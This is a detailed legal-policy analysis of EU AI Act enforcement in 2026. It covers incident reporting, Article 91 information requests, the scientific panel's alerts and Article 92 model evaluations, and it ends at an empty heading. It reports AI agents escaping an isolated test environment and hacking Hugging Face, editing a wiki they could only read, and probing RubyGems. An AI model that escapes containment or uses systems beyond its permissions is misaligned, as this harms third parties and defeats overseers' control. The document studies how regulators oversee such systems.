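The first public test of these duties came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model, and had switched off their usual safeguards against dangerous behaviour. Agents running on the models got out of what the company called a "highly isolated" environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. As TechCentral's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* recounts, Hugging Face first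 announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI admitted responsibility the following week, on 21 July. Two days later the Commission's digital spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a notification, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*.

This appears to have been a serious cybersecurity breach, which OpenAI would have had five days to report under the Code. According to its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Counting from that date, it met the deadline. A stricter official could argue that the period began on 16 July, when Hugging Face described the attack publicly, because OpenAI had just been running autonomous hacking agents at scale and had good reason to check its logs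 that day.

Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a corporate blog post" (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). He called on the Office to use its powers more actively. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology firms, described Europe's response as "silence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

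On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission directly of their incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had announced the day before that Claude models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

The two accounts can be reconciled. The Office may well have heard from OpenAI directly, so on the available evidence Benifei was probably wrong about the Office but right about everyone else in Brussels. The Commission hasn't published OpenAI's notification, so outsiders can't check when it arrived. But if OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and published its blog post on the 21st, any advance warning was probably about a day, and the attack itself had been public since the 16th. Members of the European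 Parliament don't receive these notifications, which are confidential, so Benifei could only have read the blog post.

Some lawyers doubt that OpenAI had to report anything, because Article 2 of the Act excludes the testing of models before their release, and OpenAI was testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules don't apply during the test phase, but says they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This is a sensible policy, but Article 2 doesn't state it explicitly. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing outside a laboratory to gather data. OpenAI was gathering data, but it didn't intend to gather it on Hugging Face's servers.

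The Commission has a better argument based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The exclusion covers work on a model before its release, and Sol, unlike the second model, had apparently been released. If so, OpenAI would have had to report serious incidents involving Sol wherever it was running. The argument would fail if the next escape involved only an unreleased model, and companies tend to test their most dangerous models before release. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) also concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

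Two earlier incidents exposed a different weakness, because neither became public until September. In May, thousands of OpenAI agents took over a wiki run by German software developers, which the agents were allowed to read but not edit. They posted about 18,000 messages there, apparently to swap tips about their task. The same month, according to independent security researchers, OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and looked for a way to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the attempted exploit.

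A Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which adds that the company had not reported the German incident either. This conflicts with The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, which eleven days earlier quoted Regnier as saying the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Most likely, Regnier meant the Hugging Face report, which the Commission certainly had, and the newspaper wrongly took his remark to be about the wiki. Euractiv's account is later and more specific.

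Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads "serious" narrowly. For the wiki, at least, that reading is defensible, since 18,000 unwanted posts are a nuisance but hardly serious harm to property. But the company is the first to decide whether an incident is serious. If it classifies one as minor, the Office gets no report and has nothing with which to challenge the classification. The Code's deadlines also never start if the company doesn't know what its agents did.

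### Complaints and whistleblowers

Outsiders can fill some of these gaps, as the researchers who investigated RubyGems did. The Office has opened three channels for them to submit information. When enforcement began, the European Commission described these channels and promised to keep the information confidential.

Article 89 gives businesses that build products on another company's model the right to complain about the model's provider. The complaint must give the provider's point of contact, the facts, the provisions at issue, and the reasons for thinking that the provider broke them. For example, if a provider won't tell a firm that sells a medical chatbot what the underlying model can't reliably do, the firm could cite the duty to supply documentation and attach the emails in which the provider refused. The Future of Life Institute thinks such firms are unusually well placed to complain,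 because they hold the provider's technical documentation and know the model better than the public does. But they also depend on the provider for their product, and a complaint detailed enough to be useful may reveal who wrote it. Many will probably prefer to negotiate or switch models.

Members of the public have a weaker right to complain. Anyone can use the Complaint Tool, but only for complaints about AI systems that the Office supervises, such as ChatGPT. A novelist who believes that a company trained its model on her books without a proper copyright policy can't use it, because her complaint is about the model. The Future of Life Institute suggests using Article 85 instead, which lets anyone complain to a national market surveillance authority and doesn't expressly limit complaints to AI systems. The authority must take the complaint into account and could then ask the Commission to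 act. The institute acknowledges that nobody has yet confirmed this reading in practice.

The Whistleblower Tool is for people who work with providers of AI systems or models, since they are the most likely to know about an incident that a company has misclassified or kept quiet. The EU's whistleblower directive, which works through the national laws of the member states, protects people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. An engineer in a Dublin office can therefore rely on it, but a colleague in San Francisco whose contract falls under Californian law probably can't. Most of the engineers who train and test the leading models work in the United States.

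### Compliance dialogues

When officials want more information than a report contains, they usually ask informally first. They have held technical compliance dialogues with providers since 2025, and the European Commission calls these a "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. Before August, the Commission promised to continue and, if anything, intensify the dialogues. It reserved its formal powers for cases where the dialogues aren't enough.

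In a dialogue, officials and company staff discuss how the company assesses and reduces risk, and officials can press for improvements. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as "very cooperative". His firm represents providers, so he is describing it from their perspective.

Iinformal contact is a sensible first step for several reasons. An engineer can explain in an hour why a test produced an odd result, whereas an exchange of formal letters might take months. A team of fewer than 40 people also can't run every question through the Commission's hierarchy. And a company will probably be more candid about an unsolved problem if it doesn't expect its answer to appear in a case file.

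The Commission publishes no record of its dialogues with providers, so outsiders can't tell whether it obtained real changes or only reassurance. A provider can also end a dialogue at any time. If a provider gives a misleading answer in a dialogue, the Commission may struggle to fine it, because the specific penalty for misleading information applies to formal requests. The Commission could rely instead on the provider's general duty to cooperate with it under Article 53, but it would have to show that a misleading remark in an informal meeting breached that duty.

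### A formal request under Article 91

Until August, the Office could only "engage informally" with providers, as Christoph puts it. Under Article 91, it can now compel them to answer requests for information.

The Commission can request information from a provider without suspecting a breach. It can ask for the documentation that the provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. It can also request information on behalf of the scientific panel if the panel needs it for its work.

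Before sending a request, the Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. Unlike the compliance dialogues, this one is named in Article 91 and tied to a coming request. The two sides could use it to establish which documents exist, or to narrow a question that would otherwise produce more pages than anyone could review. The dialogue is optional, so a provider can't refuse to answer a request because the Office skipped it.

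A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms. It must also state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. These requirements protect the provider, which can, for example, object to a question unrelated to the stated purpose.

The provider, or its authorised representative in the EU, must then supply the information. A lawyer may answer on the company's behalf, but the company remains responsible if the answer is wrong. The article doesn't mention a right to silence. In competition cases, the Court of Justice has held since *Orkem* (1989) that the Commission can make a company provide facts and existing documents, even damaging ones, but can't make it admit to an infringement. The same limit probably applies here. If so, the Office could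 require OpenAI to say when its agents first contacted Hugging Face's servers, but not whether it had failed in its duty to prevent that contact.

A provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine up to the same ceiling as for a breach of its main duties, even if its model turns out to be safe. "Incomplete" is probably the most important of the three words, because a company can usually hide a problem without lying, by leaving out a test that went badly. If the answers don't settle the matter, the Commission can evaluate the model itself.

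### Whether a provider can ignore a "simple" request

Mätzler reports that the Office's first letters were titled "Simple request for information", a technical term in EU competition law and under the Digital Services Act. Under those rules, a company may leave a simple request unanswered, and risks a fine only if it replies with incorrect information. To force an answer, the Commission has to adopt a formal decision. If the same applied to general-purpose AI models, a provider could ignore the letter without risking a fine.

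Article 91 of the AI Act describes only one kind of request, and it obliges the provider to supply what the Commission asks for. Article 101, which governs fines, lists failure to comply with an Article 91 request as a separate ground for a fine, alongside supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can therefore fine a provider for ignoring an Article 91 request, whatever the letter is called.

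The confusion comes from Article 75, which covers the AI systems under the Office's exclusive supervision, such as a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model. For these systems, according to Mondaq, the Office can choose between a simple request, which the company may ignore, and a request by decision. For models, Mondaq treats ignoring a request as grounds for a fine. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request is "finable on its own". Virkkunen told the European Parliament in June that such requests would "become mandatory" from August, according to Agence Europe.

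A provider that stayed silent could still contest a fine. The Commission must show intention or negligence, and the provider could say it took the word "simple" to mean that an answer was voluntary, as it does elsewhere in EU law. It could add that Article 91 requires the letter to warn only about fines for bad answers, not for silence. These arguments would more likely reduce a fine than prevent one, because the companies concerned can afford lawyers who would know that Article 101 also allows fines for silence. It is unclear why the Office chose the title. DG CNECT may have borrowed a template from its work on online platforms, or some letters may also have covered AI systems. In either case, a different title would remove the argument.

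### The requests of August 2026

The Office sent its first requests three weeks after gaining the power to do so. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI had told Soares that the first three to six months would "set the tone for years". SaferAI was one of the organisations behind an open letter that urged the Commission to use its powers with confidence.

Mätzler says the Commission sent the letters on 24 August, while Mondaq says 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Mätzler's firm represents companies that deal with the Office, and 24 August was a Monday. The Commission is unlikely to have sent formal letters to dozens of companies on the 29th, a Saturday. Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, so Mondaq probably mistook the date of the announcement for the date of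 the letters.

One set of requests concerned security, evaluation by outside experts, and how companies monitor their models after release. The other concerned copyright and the public summaries of training data. According to Boursorama, the Commission said it contacted more than 30 companies in all. In October, Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received the questions on safety and about 20 received those on copyright. These rounded numbers add up to about 30, so the Commission's figure covers both sets. Mondaq reports that the copyright set alone went to more than 30 companies, which does not match Virkkunen's numbers.

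The Commission didn't publish a list of recipients. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview with European news agencies on 9 October and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. No Chinese company had signed the Code by September, so none had promised to send the Office a safety framework or a model report. A formal request may give the Office its first substantial information about these companies' testing.

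According to Mondaq, the copyright letters went to companies that had not published a sufficiently detailed training summary and had not taken part in compliance dialogues. Companies could apparently avoid these letters by talking to the Office, which is consistent with the Office treating dialogue as its first choice. But OpenAI and Anthropic received formal requests about safety even though both had signed the Code and were in close contact with the Commission about their incidents.

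The Office can also use a request for information to tell companies what it expects, as it did with its questions on outside evaluation. Virkkunen told TVN24 that the most advanced models had become so hard to assess that evaluators need great expertise and enough time, so the Office had enclosed guidance on how companies should organise such evaluations. She has also described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act, but Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation without specifying who must carry it out. The commitment to use independent external evaluators comes from the Code, which allows exceptions, for instance when a company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. A company that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that its own staff are good enough, though it would have to justify this to officials who have already stated their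 preference in writing.

### The replies and the questions of November

etailment reported that in mid-September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to put their affairs in order and get their most advanced models under control. On 14 October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Three days later, Constantin (2026) also described the matter as an investigation in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

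The Office probably did not send a new round of requests in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reproduces the remarks Virkkunen made at a summit in Dublin, on which the Euronews report drew. She said that the Office had sent requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", which are the subjects of the August letters. The Commission can send a request simply to check whether a company complies, without opening a formal investigation. According to Bot Mutiny, Euronews also reported that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures about the summer's incidents insufficient.

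On 9 November, Virkkunen told four Portuguese journalists in Lisbon that all the companies had answered the August questions on safety and that the Office was analysing the answers. On 6 November, the Office had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic only. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Office wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, what kind had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices afterwards.

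Three months after gaining its powers, and more than a year after the reporting duty began to apply, the Office was still asking two of the world's leading developers very basic questions, including how many incidents they had had. Virkkunen, the responsible Commissioner, didn't accuse either of hiding anything, and she said they had filed incident reports, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But the Office lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought one reason was that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Benifei's complaint may have been unfair about Hugging Face, but by November Virkkunen was conceding much of his general point.

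The November questions can cover incidents that companies do not report under Article 55. That reporting duty applies only to serious incidents, and the company first judges which incidents are serious. Under Article 91, the Commission can request any information it needs to assess compliance. This plausibly includes a list of all escapes, even minor ones, so that officials can check whether the company classified each one correctly. ECO describes the new questions as a request for information but doesn't specify whether the Office sent them under Article 91. If it did, the company could face a fine for leaving out an incident like the one at RubyGems.

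Virkkunen told the journalists that the first step is always a request for information and that the Commission can also open investigations. Neither Mondaq's account of the requests nor Mätzler's, published on 2 December, mentions formal proceedings against any of the companies that received them.

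## The scientific panel and its alerts

Some of the questions the Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in November came from the scientific panel, 60 outside experts who advise the Office on general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes them as questions about recent incidents in which companies lost control of their models. The panel can also warn the Office about a model without being asked. If it sends a formal warning, called a qualified alert, the Office has two weeks to decide whether to act.

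Alerts matter most for models that the Office might otherwise overlook. A provider must notify the Commission when a model passes the compute threshold, but nobody has to report a smaller model that turns out to be unusually good at hacking. The Office's AI Safety unit has about 40 people and many reports to read. The panel's members study advanced models, so one of them has a fair chance of noticing such a model before the Office does.

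### How the Commission chose the members

Article 68 of the AI Act required the Commission to set up the panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (the Panel Regulation) contains the detailed rules. The Commission invited applications in June 2025, stopped accepting them on 14 September and announced the members on 1 June 2026.

In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during the year before its own enforcement powers began. Because selection was slow, there was no panel to send alerts for ten of those twelve months.

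Members serve for two years, and the Commission can renew their terms. The Regulation caps the panel at 60 members. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, the three other countries in the European Economic Area (EEA). Each of these 30 countries should have between one and three members, if it has suitable applicants and the panel still covers the necessary expertise.

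The members listed on the European Commission's page about the panel meet these conditions. Of the 60 members, 49 come from the EU or the EEA, one more than the required four-fifths. Every EU country has at least one member, and seven countries, including France, Germany and Poland, have the maximum of three. Liechtenstein has none. The other 11 members come from elsewhere and include Yoshua Bengio of Canada, a pioneer of deep learning, and Zhijing Jin of China.

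Applicants to the panel needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of the eight areas listed in the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). These include model evaluation, offensive hacking, providers' own security and the measurement of training compute. Not all the members are computer scientists. Maarten Herbosch, for example, co-wrote the legal analysis which found that the AI Act's reporting duty might not cover another incident like the one at Hugging Face.

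Apart from issuing alerts, the panel helps the Office develop tests and benchmarks and advises it on which models carry systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). National authorities can also ask the panel for help with their own investigations, but they must go through the Office, which decides whether the help is necessary and whether the panel has time.

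### Ties to AI companies

During their term, members can't work for a provider of AI systems or models. The Panel Regulation also rules out contracts with a provider that could affect a member's independence. The European Commission's call for applications was worded more strictly and excluded anyone who had any contract with a provider. Taken literally, that would disqualify a professor who pays for a ChatGPT subscription. The Regulation's wording is more sensible, and it prevails because it is the binding text.

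Former employees of AI companies can join the panel. Miles Brundage, one of its two American members, used to work at OpenAI. The rules don't say what happens if a member's employer has a contract with a provider. This could realistically happen, because AI companies sometimes hire independent research organisations to test their models, and the staff of those organisations are among the people best qualified for the panel.

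Every applicant had to complete a declaration of interests, which should reveal such ties. It covers jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts, seats on decision-making bodies and research funding over the previous five years, including money that went to the applicant's institution. It also covers current investments, and members must disclose relevant interests of their close family. Most of these interests don't disqualify anyone automatically. The panel's secretariat decides how to manage them, and the Commission takes possible conflicts into account when it assigns tasks. The Regulation doesn't specify whether a member with a conflict may still vote on an alert, which is a matter for the panel's rules of procedure.

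### The chair and the published record

The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher who has long worked on AI risk at the University of Cambridge, as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair. The Commission formally appoints both after the panel recommends them by a simple majority. By 18 November, Ó hÉigeartaigh was representing the panel as its chair at a Board meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

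The Commission has published the members' names, biographies and declarations of interest. The Panel Regulation also requires it to publish the panel's rules of procedure, its opinions and recommendations (except where they would reveal trade secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests), and the conclusions of any hearings. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions none of these. The panel is only five months old, so it is unlikely to have issued many opinions. The absence of the rules of procedure is more serious, because they can include further rules on how the panel votes on alerts.

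The panel has been more active than this record suggests. On 9 October it held a special meeting with Virkkunen about loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI systems that help to build their successors. A month later the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a report by the news site Rapporteur that the Commission also wanted to know whether new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. The panel had discussed both subjects in October, so it probably influenced the choice of subjects and not just the wording of the questions.

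### The two grounds for an alert

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can issue a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect either of two things:

- a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level
- a general-purpose AI model meets the conditions in Article 51 for a model with systemic risk

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard. The panel must give good grounds for thinking that a model may be dangerous, but it doesn't have to prove that it is. The risk does have to be concrete and identifiable. Evidence that a particular model can disable a type of control system used in European power grids would probably qualify, but a paper arguing that AI agents in general are becoming harder to control wouldn't. The model doesn't already have to be on the list of systemic-risk models.

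The second ground is about classification. The panel might suspect that a provider has failed to notify the Commission of a model above the compute threshold, or that a model below it qualifies under the criteria in Annex XIII. The panel does not have to show in either case that the model has done harm or is about to.

Under Article 90, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, an alert must give reasons, name a point of contact at the provider, and describe the relevant facts. It must also include anything else the panel considers relevant, such as information it gathered on its own initiative.

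### The vote and the two-week deadline

Any member can start work on an alert, but the Panel Regulation lets the panel issue one only if a simple majority of all its members agrees. With 60 members, that means 31 votes, so abstaining or failing to vote has the same effect as voting against. Members are part-time advisers with busy jobs elsewhere, and low turnout could easily block an alert.

The rules of procedure could make this easier. The Regulation allows the panel to vote by silence procedure, under which a proposal normally passes unless members object by a deadline. If the panel used this procedure for alerts, members who didn't reply would no longer block one. But it would be an odd way to issue a serious warning about a company, and the Office might reasonably give less weight to an alert that most members had not read.

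The panel sends the alert through a secure channel that the Office provides. The Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to launch a measure under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, and if it decides not to, it must close the alert. The Office must inform the Board before launching a measure, but the Board can't veto it, so this step need not cause much delay.

The word "complete" gives the Office some room to delay its decision. At any time before deciding, it can ask for more information, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the information arrives. On a literal reading, the two weeks then start again, so a question on the thirteenth day would give the Office another fortnight. The Regulation doesn't limit how often the Office can do this, so it could keep postponing a decision as long as it had plausible questions to ask.

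The Regulation doesn't require the Office to explain why it has closed an alert. This looks like an oversight, because the Regulation does require reasons when the Office refuses a national authority's request for help or the panel's request for information. General principles of EU law may well require reasons for closing an alert too, but the panel would have to rely on those principles rather than on a clear rule.

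### What an alert can lead to

If the Office acts on an alert, the usual first step will probably be a request for information under Article 91, since officials can prepare one within two weeks. The Office can also evaluate the model under Article 92 or take steps towards corrective measures under Article 93. The panel's secretariat then appoints a lead expert, called a rapporteur, and two other members to advise the Commission on the measure.

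An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as one with systemic risk, and the provider would then have the extra duties in Article 55. However, the Panel Regulation leaves designation out of its list of measures. Read strictly, it would require the Office to close an alert if the model should be designated but the Office needs no further information from the provider, because the Office isn't launching any measure under Articles 91 to 93. The Commission could still designate the model, but the two-week deadline wouldn't apply to the designation.

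The Commission can do all of this without an alert, so the main legal effect of an alert is that the Commission must decide whether to act. It has no such duty when a research paper raises concerns.

### The panel's access to information

Panel members can gather evidence from public sources and their own experiments. If at least three members want a hearing, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise one. The Commission must publish the conclusions, so hearings are a poor way to obtain confidential information from companies. The panel depends on the Office for companies' internal test results.

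Only a rapporteur can ask the Office to obtain documents from a provider, and one-third of the panel's members (20 of 60) must authorise the request. Under the Panel Regulation, the rapporteur must show that the panel couldn't complete its task without the documents and that the request goes no further than necessary. The Office considers whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account, and has two weeks to accept or refuse it. The Office must give reasons for a refusal, and regularly tells the Board about the requests it has received and what it decided.

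If the Office accepts, the Commission sends the provider a request under Article 91. Only the rapporteur and the contributors (the members appointed to work on the same task) can then read the documents, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use the documents only for the stated purpose and explain how they will stay confidential. The Office can still deny access if it foresees a security risk.

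These precautions are reasonable for documents that might describe how to defeat a model's safeguards, but they limit what most members can know when they vote on an alert. At least 31 members have to support it, and normally only three of them will have seen the provider's documents. The other 28 have to trust a summary that leaves out the confidential details.

The Commission, in consultation with the chair, may appoint a rapporteur for an alert but doesn't have to. If it doesn't, panel members who started the alert by themselves can still write it, but none of them has the right to ask for the provider's documents.

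### An alert from start to finish

Imagine that on Monday 11 January 2027 a panel member tests a new model from a company that hasn't signed the Code. The company used 6 × 10^24 floating-point operations to train it, which is below the threshold, so it had no reason to notify the Commission. The panel member gives the model ordinary hacking tools, and in 14 of 20 attempts it breaks into a copy of a booking system that hospitals in nine EU countries use.

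She tells the chair, and they agree that an alert may be necessary. She wants to know whether the company saw the same behaviour in its own tests. On 18 January the Commission appoints her as rapporteur, along with two contributors. A week later, 23 members have authorised her request for the company's test results, three more than she needs, and she sends it to the Office. The Office accepts the request on 5 February, three days before its deadline, and the Commission gives the company until 26 February to reply. The documents show that the company's testers had seen similar break-ins but considered them rare.

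On 3 March she circulates a draft alert that cites both grounds, a concrete risk to hospitals and capabilities that match those of much larger models. The alert passes when voting closes a week later, with 34 members in favour, 8 against and 18 not voting. If four of its supporters had not voted, it would have failed with 30 votes in favour and 8 against.

She sends the alert on 11 March, so the Office has until 25 March to decide. On 22 March an official asks for the complete logs of her experiments, and the alert then counts as incomplete. She supplies the logs on 31 March, which moves the deadline to 14 April. The Office informs the Board on 12 April, and the next day it decides to send the company a request for information about its safeguards. Meanwhile, the Commission begins considering whether to designate the model as having systemic risk.

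The process has taken 92 days, and the model has remained on sale throughout. The Office had the alert for 33 of those days. It spent nine waiting for the logs, and the other 24 exceeded the basic two-week deadline by ten days because the Office's question restarted it. The longest delay, nearly six weeks, came from trying to get the company's documents. If the researcher had relied on her own tests and the Office had asked no questions, the panel could have had a decision in about a month. Because an alert requires only a reason to suspect a risk, a member who thinks the danger is urgent should probably send the alert first and leave the company's documents to the Office.

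The Office could also have closed the alert on 13 April. The Panel Regulation gives the panel no right of appeal, but it does not prevent the panel from sending a new alert with better evidence.

### How independent the panel is of the Office

Panel members serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from anyone. The Office can't stop them from starting an alert, and it has no vote on whether to issue one. Sixty people from 37 countries would also be hard to control, particularly since most are academics whose careers don't depend on the Commission.

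The Commission nevertheless has a lot of influence over the panel. It chooses the members, decides every two years whether to renew their terms, and appoints the chair. The Regulation requires a recommendation from the panel on who should be chair, but doesn't expressly require the Commission to follow it. The Commission can dismiss a member who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality, and the Office can itself dismiss a member for breaking the independence rules. The Commission's call for applications added another ground for dismissal, being no longer able to contribute "effectively to the group's deliberations". The Panel Regulation contains no such ground, and it would be a bad one, because officials could easily apply it to a member who was merely difficult.

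The Office also provides the panel's secretariat, together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The secretariat manages conflicts of interest and monitors whether members follow the rules. It must also agree to the panel's rules of procedure, including those on voting, before the panel can adopt or change them.

Money may matter more in practice. Members are paid only when they act as rapporteur or contributor on a task that the Office has requested. A member who helps the Office design a benchmark is therefore paid, but one who spends three weeks preparing an alert on her own initiative is not. This is unlikely to deter someone who has found a seriously dangerous model, but it could well deter the routine checking that would find one.

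The 5 November list of members includes Alessandro Abate, which is also the name of the Office's new lead scientific adviser. If he holds both positions, he can vote on whether to send an alert to the department he works for. The Regulation's outright bans wouldn't prevent this, because they cover only ties to providers. However, the list may be out of date, and one vote out of 60 would rarely change the result.

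There is a good case for keeping the panel close to the Office. The panel has no legal personality and no staff, so somebody has to check its members for conflicts of interest, pay their travel expenses and keep companies' confidential information secure. The Office already handles such information from providers. A separate secretariat would cost money and compete with the Office for the few specialists willing to work in Brussels on a public salary.

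The Office's control over requests for information is also easy to defend. A company can face a large fine if it doesn't answer a request properly, and it would be strange to let any 20 outside researchers impose that burden, especially when some may work on similar technology. The Commission has to justify its demands, and a company can challenge it in court. The arrangement also helps the panel, because the Commission's authority backed the panel's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

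These arguments don't justify the whole arrangement, however. The Office could protect trade secrets and still give reasons for closing an alert, and a shortage of specialists doesn't justify leaving own-initiative work unpaid. The Commission could correct both problems by amending its own Regulation. For now, the Office can't prevent an alert that 31 members want to send, but it can make one harder to prepare and then dismiss it without explanation.

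### Whether the panel has issued an alert

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the panel had issued a qualified alert. The European Commission's account of the 23 November meeting, the panel's first in person, covers the panel's work since October and mentions only the questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. Members spent that afternoon discussing the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

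This doesn't quite prove that there was no alert. The Panel Regulation requires the Commission to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations but doesn't mention alerts, and an alert based on a company's documents would contain a lot of material that nobody is allowed to publish. If the Office had closed an alert, the Regulation wouldn't have required it to tell even the Board.

The panel probably hasn't issued an alert yet, and it had little reason to. The best-known incidents of 2026 involved OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office was already questioning both companies, so an alert about either would have required it to decide whether to begin questioning that was already under way.

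## How the Commission can test a model

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do it. The Commission needs this power because a request for information can only produce what a company already knows about its model. If the company never tested whether the model can sabotage a power grid, for example, the Commission cannot find out by asking.

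### The two grounds for an evaluation

The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, allows the Office to evaluate a model for either of two reasons:

- to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information from formal requests is insufficient
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after the scientific panel has issued a qualified alert about a concrete risk

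A compliance check can cover any general-purpose model. A test could show, for example, that a model reproduces text from sources that its public training summary leaves out. But the Office must first ask the provider for information, and it can test for compliance only if the answers are insufficient. It must also give reasons when it requests access to the model, so a provider could argue in court that its answers were sufficient.

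The Office can investigate systemic risk without waiting for written answers, so it could go straight from an alert to a test. However, this kind of investigation can only cover models in the systemic-risk class. In the hypothetical case of the hospital booking system, the model was below the compute threshold, so the Commission would have to designate it before investigating its hacking abilities. A compliance check would be of little use there, because Article 53 doesn't require providers of ordinary models to limit those abilities.

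In both cases the Office must consult the Board first. The Board can advise against an evaluation but can't stop it. The Office may also open a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting access, to learn how the provider tested the model and what safeguards it has. This could save a lot of work if the provider has already run the right test and officials need to repeat only part of it.

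### The access decision

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Procedural Regulation, sets out how the Commission requests access to a model. It entered into force on 10 August 2026. The Commission requests access through a formal decision, which must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, set a deadline, and mention the fines for refusing.

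The Procedural Regulation lists several kinds of access the Commission may request. The simplest is through an application programming interface (API), the channel that customers' software uses to send text to a model and receive its replies. The others are internal access, access to the source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while someone is using it.

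The Commission published a draft for comment in March 2026. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) quotes a phrase from the draft that caused particular concern, "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that this standard would differ from company to company. It proposed limiting access to what was necessary and proportionate to the aims of the evaluation.

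The final text partly does this by requiring the access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". But the access can include, and "is not limited to", what employees have, so a company can't refuse to provide an inspection tool merely because none of its own staff use one.

The trade association CCIA Europe (2026) wanted the Commission to use APIs first and deeper access only as a last resort. The software industry group BSA (2026) also raised concerns about the scope of these powers. The Commission did not adopt a fixed order, and Article 92 doesn't clearly require one. But CCIA Europe points out that Article 78 limits officials to data that is strictly necessary. A demand for the weights would be open to challenge if a test through an API would answer the question.

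A provider can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, but it must normally comply in the meantime unless the court suspends the decision. AI & Partners had asked for a way to contest the terms before complying, but the final text doesn't include one.

The Commission also added a power that the quoted draft lacked. It can now set minimum technical requirements, including how quickly the model must respond and how much work it must handle at once. These requirements can determine whether a test is possible.

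Suppose that a model does something dangerous in 3% of attempts. The chance of seeing no dangerous behaviour in 100 attempts is:

0.97^100 ≈ 0.05

The model would therefore pass a test of 100 attempts about one time in twenty. To detect a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 attempts with the same confidence, evaluators need about 3,000 attempts. If each attempt takes two hours, the test takes 6,000 hours, which is 50 days with five sessions running at once or two and a half days with 100. A provider that offered only five sessions could make the test impractical without refusing anything. The Procedural Regulation also prohibits technical constraints that materially impede an evaluation, though it doesn't specify who pays for the computing.

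### What a test through an API can't show

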